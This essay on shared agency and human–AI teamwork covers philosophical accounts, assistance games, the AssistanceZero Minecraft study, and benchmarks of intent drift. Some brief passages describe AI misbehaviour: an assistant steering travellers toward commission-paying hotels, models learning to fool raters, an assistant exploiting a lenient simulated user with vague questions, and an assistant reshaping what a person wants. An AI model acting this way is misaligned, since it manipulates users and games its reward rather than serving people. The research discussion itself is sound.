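The philosopher John Searle argued that acting together depends on what people intend as well as on what they do. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes, several people in a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a performance. They are acting together in the performance but not when they run from the rain.

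Michael Bratman, also a philosopher, proposed an influential account of those intentions in 1992. Bratman (1999), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, a reprint of that paper, gives the example of a duet in which each singer tries to respond to what the other intends and does. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises the conditions:

- Mutual responsiveness: each person adjusts to changes in what the other intends and does.
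- Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together.
- Mutual support: each is prepared to help the other in at least some circumstances.
- Meshing subplans: their detailed plans are compatible, and they intend to keep them that way. Two people don't share an intention to paint a house if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple.
- Common knowledge: all of this is out in the open between them.

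Bratman's later lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* applies the account to two people travelling to Boston. Each has to intend that the trip happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of the car. But they can have different reasons for going, so an AI could help a traveller get to Boston without caring about Boston. An overly manipulative motive, however, can undermine the claim that an activity is shared. A travel assistant that steers people toward hotels that pay its developer a commission might be very responsive to travellers and still be using them.

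Computer scientists turned similar ideas into a specification for software. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, described two people, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make dessert together. To have what Grosz and Kraus call a SharedPlan, they need three things:

1. They both believe, and know that they both believe, that a certain way of making the dinner will work. The method can be incomplete.
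2. Each intends that the dinner get made and that the other succeed with their part of it.
3. Someone has a plan for each part, either alone or with the other person.

Grosz and Kraus distinguished intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Kate intends to make the appetiser, so she has to find and follow a recipe. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagne. He will cook it himself, but she will leave him the pan he needs and tell him if she is running late. Neither has to know the details of the other's recipe.

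Much use of AI today is closer to what Grosz and Kraus call contracting out, as when Dan gets his son to chop the onions. The son can chop them well without thinking about the dessert.

### What an AI could achieve by behaviour alone

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to help her get to a morning meeting in Boston. Some of Bratman's conditions concern only what the assistant does, and others require more.

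| Condition | What it would mean for the assistant | Could behaviour alone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual responsiveness | It searches again when she says the meeting has moved. | Yes |
| Meshing subplans | It rejects a flight that lands after her hotel's front desk closes. | Yes |
| Mutual support | It looks for another route when the airline cancels her flight. | Yes, if it also helps in situations nobody planned for |
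| Commitment to the trip | It keeps working toward Boston and rules out options that conflict with getting there. | Disputed |
| Common knowledge | She knows what it is doing, and it can tell what she knows. | No, because this also depends on her |

The dispute about commitment depends on what an intention is. Searle holds that the dancers have a special kind of intention that the other people in the park lack, and that behaviour alone can't supply it. Bratman describes intentions largely by their function, which is to make a person look for means, rule out conflicting options and stick to a plan unless something new comes up. Software could have internal states with the same function. Bratman also claims only that his conditions are enough for acting together, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could make it possible too. So an assistant that lacked humanlike intentions might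 still act together with the traveller.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offers a rival account, in which people who act together are jointly committed, so one of them can't drop out or substantially change the plan without the other's agreement. That would be a bad rule for an AI assistant, because the traveller must be free to cancel without the assistant's agreement. It makes more sense to let her stop at any time but require the assistant to warn her before it gives up.

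For designers, behaviour matters most, including what the assistant would do in situations that haven't come up yet. The people in the park and the dancers would behave differently if the rain stopped halfway to the shelter. Likewise, an assistant that has only learned to book flights might look identical to one set up to get the traveller to her meeting until the airline cancels her flight.

### What the assistant has to keep track of

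To behave well in those situations, the assistant needs a usable model of the traveller's goal, what she believes about the trip, what she can do herself and what she is likely to do next. It also needs to model who is responsible for each part of the work and what she believes about the assistant.

Psychologists who study human teams divide this knowledge differently. In 1993, Janis Cannon-Bowers and colleagues proposed four parts of a shared mental model, which Lim and Klein (2006) describe in *Team mental models and team performance*.

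| Part | What it covers | What the travel assistant would model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Procedures, strategies and conditions | Her goal, the fare rules, and what happens if a flight is late |
| Equipment | The technology the team uses | The booking sites and the assistant's own limits |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms and how members work together | Whether it may pay without asking, and who books the hotel |
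| Team | Members' knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses | What she knows about Boston, and whether she can sleep on a plane |

People predict the traveller's likely next act from the other parts of the model, so it isn't a separate part. Her beliefs about the assistant fit awkwardly into the scheme, because the assistant is both equipment and a member of the team, but they still matter. If she wrongly thinks it has checked whether she needs a visa, she won't check for herself, and the assistant can correct her only if it can tell that she thinks so. Correcting such beliefs might also help the team, since earlier studies that *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reviews found that teams tend to do better when people see the AI more accurately.

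*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) presents a program that estimates what each person on a simulated search-and-rescue team believes and, separately, what the team believes in common. When one person's belief differs from the team's, an AI could correct the mistake before someone searches the wrong room.

The evidence that shared mental models help comes mainly from teams of people. Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, members rated how closely pairs of statements were related, such as one about trust between members and one about accepting the leader's decisions. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six military tasks. Teams scored higher when their members had more similar models of the task, and also when they had more similar models of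 how the team worked together. Teams whose models were closer to those of three experienced officers also did better.

A traveller and her assistant could agree perfectly and both have the wrong airport in mind, so similar models aren't necessarily accurate. The study also can't show that similar models caused the better scores, because soldiers in good teams may come to see things alike. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu and colleagues, 2000), a laboratory experiment with two-person teams, found that teams with similar models performed better because they worked together better. A 2005 laboratory study by the same lead researcher found this only for models of the task.

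In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out that team members don't all need to know the same things, as long as people understand the differences well enough to coordinate. They see a more basic problem in how designers approach shared understanding, because explanations help a person form a model of the AI while the AI often keeps no model of the person. They also cite research in which language models did less than people to check for mutual understanding and seemed to assume it was there.

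Giving an AI more background doesn't necessarily solve this. Lindley and colleagues cite another study in which project context files made AI agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful. The files could record what a team had decided, but the agents still had to work out how those decisions applied to the task.

### Inferring a goal from one action

The traveller hasn't told the assistant whether she wants the cheapest trip or a rested arrival, so it starts by giving each goal a probability of 1/2. Then she opens a flight for the evening before the meeting.

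Suppose she would do this with probability 0.2 if she wanted the cheapest trip and 0.6 if she wanted to arrive rested. Bayes' rule says how far the act should change the assistant's estimate. For each goal, multiply its earlier probability by the probability of the act under that goal, then divide by the total for all the goals:

P(rested | act) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

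The assistant now has to choose between booking the evening flight and asking her what she wants. Suppose a right booking is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and asking a question −1 because it takes her time. Booking now is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. If she can answer accurately, asking leads to the right booking and is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant should ask.

If she opens more evening flights and each counts as fresh evidence, the balance shifts.

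| Evening flights opened | Probability that she wants to arrive rested | Value of booking now | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 75% | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 90% | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 96% | 9.3 | 9 |

The assistant should stop asking once it is 95% sure. At that point it has a 5% chance of making a mistake, which would lower its score by 20 points, from 10 to −10. The expected loss is therefore 1 point, the same as the penalty for asking a question. If free cancellation cut the loss from a mistake to 4 points, the assistant could book once it was 75% sure. If a mistake lowered the score by 100 points, it would have to be 99% sure.

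But three clicks in one search may not be three separate pieces of evidence. If she opened all three flights because they were next to each other on the page, counting each click separately would repeat the mistake of the adjuster who counted one photograph twice.

### The assistance game

An assistance game extends this reasoning from one decision to a whole job. It is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI share one reward that only the person knows at the start. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced it in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDPs", and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it with these elements:

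| Element | Meaning | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Which flights are available and what she has booked |
| *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ | The actions open to the person and the assistant | She opens a flight, and it asks or books |
| Θ | The possible goals, of which θ is the true one | Cheapest trip or rested arrival |
| *p*(*s*₁, θ) | How likely each starting state and goal are | 1/2 for each goal |
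| *R* | The reward that both receive | 10, −10, or −1 for a question |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight | How much she minds waiting |

At each step, the person and the assistant both act, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on what they did. The person chooses her actions knowing the state and θ. The assistant doesn't know θ, so it has to choose from the history of what both of them have done. The aim is to maximise the expected total

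*J* = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ) ]

where the sum runs over all the steps *t*. If the person's way of acting is fixed, the assistant's best policy is the one that makes *J* as large as possible.

The assistant asks questions, though the game has no rule requiring it, because asking raises the expected reward when the assistant is unsure about θ and a mistake would be serious. For the same reason, it can begin with work that would help under every likely goal, such as finding out when the meeting starts.

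This differs from the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate responses and the model is trained to produce ones they rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so a model can learn to win approval without being useful. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that this method usually judges one response at a time, which discourages a model from asking a question that would only help later. In an assistance game, a booking that leaves the traveller exhausted scores badly even if the assistant's confident description pleased her when she agreed to it.

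During training, the developers choose θ themselves, so they can use it to compute the assistant's reward. When the assistant works for a real traveller, nobody can give it her θ, so it has to infer θ as it learned to do in training.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had mostly tried assistance games on problems with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much harder one in the video game *Minecraft*. A person and an AI assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. They share a score, gaining a point for each correct action and losing one for each wrong action. The building space is only 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but it allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

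Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, guided by a reward. PPO could easily build a house when it had the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing. Most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so early in training PPO mainly learned to stop placing them. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's own actions had helped. PPO had to learn both what the person wanted and how to act on it from the same noisy reward.

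Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. An assistant that gets no reward for the person's work has a reason to get in her way and do the work itself.

Their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero searches ahead through possible moves, which it can do because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The Minecraft assistant knows neither the goal nor what the person will do, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both separately from choosing its actions:

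1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done and estimates which type of block belongs in each position.
2. The network also predicts the person's next action.
3. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions and estimate the reward from each.
4. It picks a promising action, and the network learns from the search to choose such actions directly.
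5. During training, the network compares its predictions with the real plan and the person's real actions, and corrects them.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated person to imitate human players, then tested the assistants with it on houses the assistants had never seen.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built | Share of the house finished |
|---|---|---|---|
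| None | 200 | – | 71% |
| Standard PPO | 203 | 0% | 72% |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% | 74% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% | 80% |

The simulated person did about a fifth less work with AssistanceZero and finished more of the house. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so the advantage came from what it had learned, not from extra computing time during the game.

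After a practice round, sixteen real people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

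That is good evidence of augmentation in one game. However, the study is small, and it didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings, the method that assistance games are meant to replace. The researchers thought that method would be hard to adapt to Minecraft. So the study can't show that assistance games work better. The players also had a see-through blueprint of the finished house, which gave them a clearer view of what they wanted than most people have when they start a job.

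### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language models this way. Each message would count as an action, and θ would be a written description of something a person might want. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had done what the person wanted. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. If the person couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would still have a reason to fix bugs that the person hadn't noticed.

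*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents REVOIR, an assistance game for AI agents that can both talk and act. REVOIR describes possible goals in ordinary language, so developers don't have to turn each one into a grid or a formula. It predicts how the user would respond by prompting a language model to play someone with each possible goal. To make the test more realistic, its developers gave it a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it has to help.

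The traveller might leave before answering every question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training one assistant with patient simulated users, who answer a set number of questions, and another with impatient ones, who may leave at any time. The researchers expected the assistant trained with impatient users to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. For example, it would ask whether the traveller minds a dawn start before asking about an aisle seat.

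Models without such training can be poor at this. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on a block-stacking task. The models were given a person's plan and part of the person's goal, and had to state the whole goal. For example, a model might be told that one block had to end up on another but not that the person also wanted to finish holding a third. On average, the models identified well under half of the hidden parts, and none asked a question, though the prompts gave them little encouragement to ask because they requested an answer in a single attempt. These open models are also weaker than the best commercial ones, so the result shows a type of failure to watch for more than it measures what current AI can do.

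### When the AI misreads the person

The accuracy of an assistant's inference about a goal depends on its model of how people with that goal behave. Suppose the traveller's booking site lists evening flights first, so she is equally likely to open one whichever goal she has. Her clicks are then no evidence about her goal, and the true probability stays at 50% however many she makes. An assistant that still uses 0.2 and 0.6 as the probabilities of an evening click under the two goals will grow more confident with each one, reach 96% after three, and book. It expects booking to be worth 9.3, but booking is actually worth 0, and asking her would have been worth 9.

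*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. What an action reveals about a person's goal depends on her entire way of acting, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If the traveller knows the assistant is watching, she might open an evening flight just to show it what she wants, and that one click would then deserve much more weight. The paper's analysis also leaves out actions that would be extremely unlikely under any goal. This simplification is reasonable for a block-building example, but real users click on things by mistake.

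The Minecraft researchers measured how much the model of the person matters. They tried eight simulated people, including two that acted almost perfectly to finish the house and built about 80% of it in three minutes, while real players built 25%. Assistants that trained with these near-perfect builders did worst when tested with the other simulated people. The best assistants trained with simulations that combined planning with imitation of human play. The researchers built those simulations from only 18 recorded games by five people, so a useful model of people doesn't always need a huge amount of data. But people building small houses from a blueprint probably differ less from one another than people planning their travel.

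Language models make it easier to simulate a person, but assistants can exploit the simulation. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant learned to ask a very cooperative simulated user whether there was anything else it would like to add, and the user responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. A real traveller might answer "no" and then be annoyed by the booking. The question earned high rewards in training but failed in harder situations that needed precise questions. The researchers then trained the assistant with a stricter simulated user that didn't reward such vague questions.

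### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals the assistant is considering. Suppose the traveller wants an evening flight because she is having dinner with her sister. Her clicks push the assistant toward "rested", the only goal on its list that fits them. It may then book a quiet flight that lands at ten, after dinner. Asking her won't help much if the only options it offers are cheap and rested.

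One remedy is to keep some probability for goals that the assistant hasn't thought of. For example, "something else" might start at 10% and the other two goals at 45% each, with a probability of 0.4 that someone with an unknown goal would open an evening flight. After three clicks, "rested" then reaches only 91%, compared with 96% before, and "something else" is still at 6%. Since 91% is below the 95% the assistant needs, it should ask what the evening is for. However, it will also ask some travellers unnecessarily, when they did just want to sleep.

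Describing goals in words, as REVOIR does, lets an AI consider more of them, because a language model could come up with the dinner itself. If it doesn't, the question has to be open enough for the traveller to mention the dinner.

A very large set of goals can also leave out something important. The 10⁴⁰⁰ goals in Minecraft cover almost every way the house could look, but not who should build it. The assistant earns a point for a correct roof tile even if the player was looking forward to doing the roof. That is a small loss in a game, but an employee who wanted to learn to write a report would lose more if an assistant with the same kind of reward finished it for her.

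### People who don't know what they want

The assistance game assumes that the person fully knows θ from the start. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, list people's difficulty in stating their goals as one of the main obstacles to aligning AI with them. Some people know what they want but can't easily put it into words, and an assistant can learn it from what they choose or correct. Others haven't decided what they want, so the assistant has no settled goal to infer yet.

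This changes the value of asking a question. Suppose the traveller hasn't given the matter much thought, and her answer has only an 80% chance of matching what she will later be glad of. Asking her and following her answer is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5, the same as booking after one click without asking. If the assistant instead showed her two flights side by side, with each one's price and the hours of sleep it allowed, her answer might be 95% reliable, which would raise the value of asking to 8.

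Showing her options could also influence what she decides. In the assistance game, θ is fixed, so the assistant can't gain by changing it. But if the traveller forms her preference while looking at the options, the assistant could score well by making the easiest flight to book look like the best one.

Bratman's theory handles indecision more naturally. He points out that people normally settle part of a plan and leave the rest until later, because they can't work everything out in advance and will know more by then. Someone can firmly intend to visit her sister in Boston without having decided how to get from the airport to her sister's home. Grosz and Kraus also allowed for partial plans, which account for much of the complexity of their definitions. An assistant built on this idea would track what the traveller had settled, what she had left open and when she needed to decide, rather than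 treat every open matter as a hidden preference.

An assistant can also help without inferring a goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes training an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text, such as routine program code, and to stop where the person has a real choice to make. The aim is to get people quickly to a point where they have many options. A travel assistant of this kind might fill in passport details and leave the choice of flight to the traveller.

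This avoids a wrong guess about her goal but limits how much the assistant can do. One of the Minecraft assistants similarly acted only when it was confident what the player would do next, and it saved the simulated person about 5 actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. An assistant that only fills in forms also couldn't warn the traveller that the flight she was about to choose would land after her sister's dinner.

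## How a change of context changes what a person intends

An assistance game holds the person's goal fixed for the whole job. That suits a short round of *Minecraft*, but the traveller may ask for a flight to Boston weeks before she leaves, and the facts her intent depends on can change in the meantime. An assistant that correctly worked out what she wanted when she asked could still do the wrong thing later.

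Changes differ in what they require of the assistant. Imagine someone who goes out to buy milk because a friend is coming for coffee.

| What happens | Buying milk | The trip to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| The plan stops serving the goal | The shop is shut, but the friend will still want milk. | The airline moves the evening flight to 11 p.m., but the traveller still wants to arrive rested. |
| The person drops or replaces the goal | The friend cancels. | The client moves the meeting online. |
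| A question brings out a new preference | The shopkeeper asks whether the friend drinks oat milk, and the shopper decides to get some. | The assistant asks if she minds a stop in New York, and she realises she would like a day there. |
| The other party changes the preference | The shopkeeper has spent months telling customers that ordinary milk is bad for them, and the shopper has come to agree. | The assistant has praised dawn flights so often that she now prefers them. |

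When a person's plan fails, the assistant can look for another way to reach the same goal within the limits she has set. That doesn't help if she no longer has the goal, as when she no longer needs to go to Boston and the assistant finds her a better flight there. If a question brings out a preference she had never considered, the assistant can now plan around it, though it didn't misread her before. If the assistant itself has changed what she wants, her satisfaction no longer shows that it has helped her.

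Her behaviour may not reveal which of these has happened. If she starts looking at trains, she may have heard about the new departure time, or she may be planning a different trip.

### Why people stick to plans

People don't treat every new fact as a reason to start again, and usually they shouldn't, though an assistant could. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for settling things in advance. Thinking takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. They also have to coordinate with others and make their own plans fit together. Once the traveller has settled on the evening flight, she can book a hotel and tell her sister when she will land. Neither would be much use if she kept reconsidering the flight.

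Bratman therefore treats not reconsidering a plan as the default. Some news does require a person to reconsider. For example, the traveller can't rationally intend to take a flight that she knows the airline has cancelled. But she has no reason to reconsider if she learns that her flight also has more legroom. The hard cases lie in between. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, then finds that the theatre tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or learns on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead.

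Whether people should reconsider a plan depends on whether they would change their minds and whether the gain would be worth the trouble. Someone who plans to go to the theatre can reasonably go, even if he would have chosen to hear a quartet had he stopped to think. Similarly, a traveller might save $30 by flying an hour later than she planned. She would choose the later flight if she were starting from scratch, but she is right not to reconsider now, because she would have to compare the flights, reschedule her taxi and tell her sister.

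People rarely decide case by case whether to reconsider an intention, since making that decision also takes thought. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges a habit by how well it serves the person in the long run.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for software, in which a program's plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani, 2024) explains how the program handles new options. By default it ignores any that conflict with its plan, but a separate check can make it consider one anyway. Cariani gives the example of someone with train tickets and a hotel booking for a Broadway musical, who hears that a favourite artist will be playing near home in Washington. The check only puts the concert back on the list of options. If the person chooses the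 concert, they still have to revise the rest of the plan by cancelling the hotel and selling the tickets.

The check has to take less effort than the deliberation it saves, so it can't always predict what deliberation would decide. Cariani proposes that a program reopen a plan when a conflicting option is good enough in one respect that the program can assess with almost no effort. With flights, that could be the price. The assistant might mention a flight that costs $200 less but not one that costs $30 less. This rule would miss a flight that was slightly better in every respect.

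Cariani points out that a program doesn't need such a filter if deliberation takes little enough effort. An AI assistant can compare thousands of flights easily, so saving its own effort matters less than it did in 1988. But the traveller's attention is still scarce, and the assistant needs it whenever a change would affect her goal or her limits.

### How an answer goes out of date

Suppose the assistant is 97% sure that the traveller wants to arrive rested. If a right booking is worth 10 points, a wrong one −10 and a question −1, the assistant can book without asking once it is 95% sure, so it may go ahead here.

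Instead, three weeks pass. There is now a 10% chance that her goal has been redrawn, in which case she is equally likely to want a rested arrival or the cheapest trip. The assistant's confidence becomes

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.923

or 92.3%. Booking is now worth 0.923 × 10 − 0.077 × 10 = 8.46, while asking is worth 9. The assistant should ask again, even though she has done nothing to suggest a change.

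If *h* is the chance that her goal has been redrawn and *p* was the earlier confidence, the new confidence is *p*(1 − *h*) + *h*/2. Starting from 97%, confidence falls below the threshold when *h* is just over 4%. If her goal has a 1% chance of being redrawn each day, the assistant can book for four days without asking, but not on the fifth. Even if her answer were perfectly accurate, the assistant could rely on it for only ten days.

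An assistant that followed this rule mechanically would bother the person with about nine questions over three months, for a total penalty of 9, which would cancel nearly all the value of a correct booking. But its uncertainty does no harm until a decision depends on it, so the assistant can wait and ask once, just before it pays for the flight.

The value of asking also varies. If the traveller is busy and an interruption subtracts 2, asking is worth only 8, and the assistant should book without asking at 92.3%. If earlier questions have made her so impatient that her answers are right only 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. A question can also reopen a decision on which she has built other plans, which was Bratman's concern.

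The 10% is a guess, and the assistant could improve it by watching the context. If it can see from her calendar that the meeting hasn't moved, the chance that she has a new goal may be tiny. If the client has cancelled, the chance may be close to 100%.

Lindley and colleagues describe a similar problem with the files that teams share with AI agents. A plan can remain in a file after the reason for it has gone, and an agent that opens the file may carry it out. They describe teamwork as a cycle in which people and agents build an understanding, act on it, let it drift and have to rebuild it. They suggest looking for consequential moments to decide when to rebuild, and the moment before a payment could be one. Their framework draws on studies of two teams and on their own work with agents, and they haven't yet tested it.

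### Requests that outlive their withdrawal

Even if the traveller announces every change, the assistant may not act on them properly. In a failure called intent drift, a request the user has withdrawn or replaced still affects what the AI does. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced IntentFlux, a test for this failure, in September.

The researchers started with tasks whose answers can be marked reliably, such as writing a piece of code, solving a maths problem or querying a database. They split each task's requirements into separate items. A simulated user then revealed the items over a conversation, adding some and deleting or replacing others. For example, the user might ask for one programming language and later switch to another, or impose a constraint and then withdraw it. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would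 change the mark. At the end, the user asked for the answer without summing up which requirements still applied.

Eight models attempted 125 tasks, both in this form and with the final requirements stated at once. The table gives the share of tasks on which four of them earned full marks.

| Model | Stated at once | Light revision | Heavy revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 |
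| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 |

Under heavy revision, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 23 of the tasks, down from 74. All eight models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points. The starting rates look low partly because 42 of the tasks asked for summaries or descriptions of data, which were marked on a sliding scale where full marks are very hard to get. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are also older than the models in Epoch's tests, and newer models may lose less.

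Heavy revision makes a conversation longer, and the length alone could confuse a model. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a user give Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements at the start, then spend just as many turns confirming that nothing had changed. The model's average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734, compared with 0.469 in equally long conversations with revisions and 0.778 when it got everything in a single message. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss. On maths problems, however, the model did as badly in the long conversations without revisions as in those with them.

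The drop in scores reflects several kinds of failure, and following a withdrawn request is only one of them. In the conversations without revisions, the model had every requirement from the start, while in the others it received them gradually. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that models can lose track of a task when its details arrive this way. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that models often correctly left out a requirement the user had deleted. In tasks that used software tools, a common mistake was to pick up a replacement value but put it in the wrong place.

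Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-122B carry out 100 tasks in simulated delivery, shop and travel services. When the user revised the requirements, the model's average score fell from 0.697 to 0.594. The score recovered when the user restated the final requirements at the end. The model completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three conditions, so the revisions affected only its partial scores on the other tasks.

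### Keeping a list of live requirements

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to keep track of what the user still wants. Zhang and colleagues built a system called StateForge that does this without retraining the AI:

1. After each message from the user, a tracking model updates a list of the requirements that still hold.
2. It removes any conclusion that depended on a requirement the user has dropped. Say the traveller asked for a hotel near the airport and the assistant planned to use its shuttle bus. If she switches to a hotel downtown, the shuttle has to go too.
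3. StateForge puts the list just before the user's latest message, where the AI will see it as it prepares an answer.
4. A final check compares the answer with the format the user asked for, and can trigger another attempt.

The researchers compared StateForge with two programs that shorten the conversation instead. The scores in this table come from a different run than the 0.469 above, so they can be compared only with each other.

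| What the AI worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.367 |
| A running summary | 0.354 |
| A compacted conversation | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfect list | 0.549 |
| The final requirements in one message | 0.778 |

Summarising didn't reliably help, perhaps because a summary can keep both an old value and its replacement without making clear which one holds. StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Mistakes in its list caused some of the rest, since the AI did better with a perfect list, but even then it scored far lower than it did with a single message.

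This most likely happened because the AI still had the whole conversation in its context, including the abandoned requests and the conclusions it had drawn from them. The old material interfered even though the AI had the right requirements. An assistant could instead start a new conversation with only a list of the current requirements, which is close to what the last row of the table measures. But it would then lose any useful information missing from the list, and it would have no record to check the list against for mistakes.

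A plain recap of the conversation may help as much as the list. In a rerun that gave each method the same computing budget, StateForge scored 0.428 and the recap scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An assistant might therefore get much of the benefit by restating the job before it acts. It could tell the traveller that it is about to book the Tuesday evening flight and a downtown hotel for under $600, and ask her to correct anything that is out of date. That checks several requirements with roughly the effort of one question.

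In *IACM-RL*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to keep its own record of the user's goals and to mark details as outdated when the user replaces them. Their training conversations distinguish between users who change a request and users who interrupt it with another task. An assistant needs to make the same distinction, because a traveller who asks about the weather while booking a trip to Boston hasn't abandoned the booking. Zhu and colleagues report that the model made fewer errors from outdated information than the methods they compared it with.

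### Changes that nobody announces

The users in IntentFlux always say what they have changed. A real traveller might cancel her dinner plans without telling the assistant, forgetting that it chose her flight around them. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a test of such silent changes.

In the test, an AI either shops online for a simulated customer or handles the customer's request to a retailer or an airline. The customer's first message has a fault, such as a missing price limit or a false assumption. In the standard version, the customer starts with 10 points of patience. Each question uses up 2 points and each rejected proposal uses up 4, so the AI can ask three questions and have one proposal rejected before the patience runs out. It then has to submit its best attempt.

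The customer may also change goals without saying so. This can happen as the customer's patience runs down, or because the AI has asked about something the customer could reconsider, as when the assistant's question made the traveller think of New York. Questions can make a change happen sooner, but they can't raise the maximum number of changes, so an AI isn't penalised with extra changes for asking a lot.

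Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks with and without these changes, using an AI that couldn't ask questions and one that could.

| Tasks | Goal fixed, no questions | Goal fixed, questions | Goal may change, no questions | Goal may change, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | 61.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Retail | 73.4% | 86.9% | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| Airline | 56.9% | 62.5% | 46.6% | 55.3% |

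When goals could change, asking clarifying questions raised success on retail tasks from 49.9% to 67.6% but made little difference to web shopping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that questions help more in the retail and airline tasks because there the AI changes customers' records, so misreading the customer has larger consequences. On all three kinds of task, questions helped more when the goal could change than when it was fixed, although the airline results varied considerably between runs.

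On retail tasks, even the AI that asked questions scored 19 points lower when the customer's goal could change. In about 72% of its failures after a relevant change, what it did would have been correct for the customer's previous goal, so it had identified that goal but had not updated it.

The AI's success also depended on the customer. It succeeded 77% of the time with retail customers who had extra patience and volunteered information, but 41% of the time with less patient customers who refused to answer half of its questions. An assistant tested only on cooperative people will seem better at following what people want than it is.

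The simulation picks the customer's new goal at random from a set of workable alternatives. It can therefore test whether an AI notices the change, but not whether a good question helps a person discover what she prefers.

Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from ten weeks of use of an unnamed commercial AI agent to see how often AI misreads people in practice. Two AI models judged whether the user's later messages had corrected or changed the original request. Among the sessions on which the judges agreed, 23.7% showed some misread intent. That figure covers unclear requests and false assumptions as well as changes of mind. It leaves out sessions with only one user message, many of which may have gone smoothly. The sessions with misread intent used more tool calls and got lower quality scores, though harder tasks could have caused both.

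### When the assistant changes what a person wants

It can be hard to tell whether a question has uncovered a preference or created one. The traveller may have wanted a day in New York all along, or the assistant may have given her the idea. The difference hardly matters for a day in New York, but it matters more if the assistant is rewarded for satisfying her, because it can earn that reward by learning to serve her wishes or by changing them into wishes that are easier to serve.

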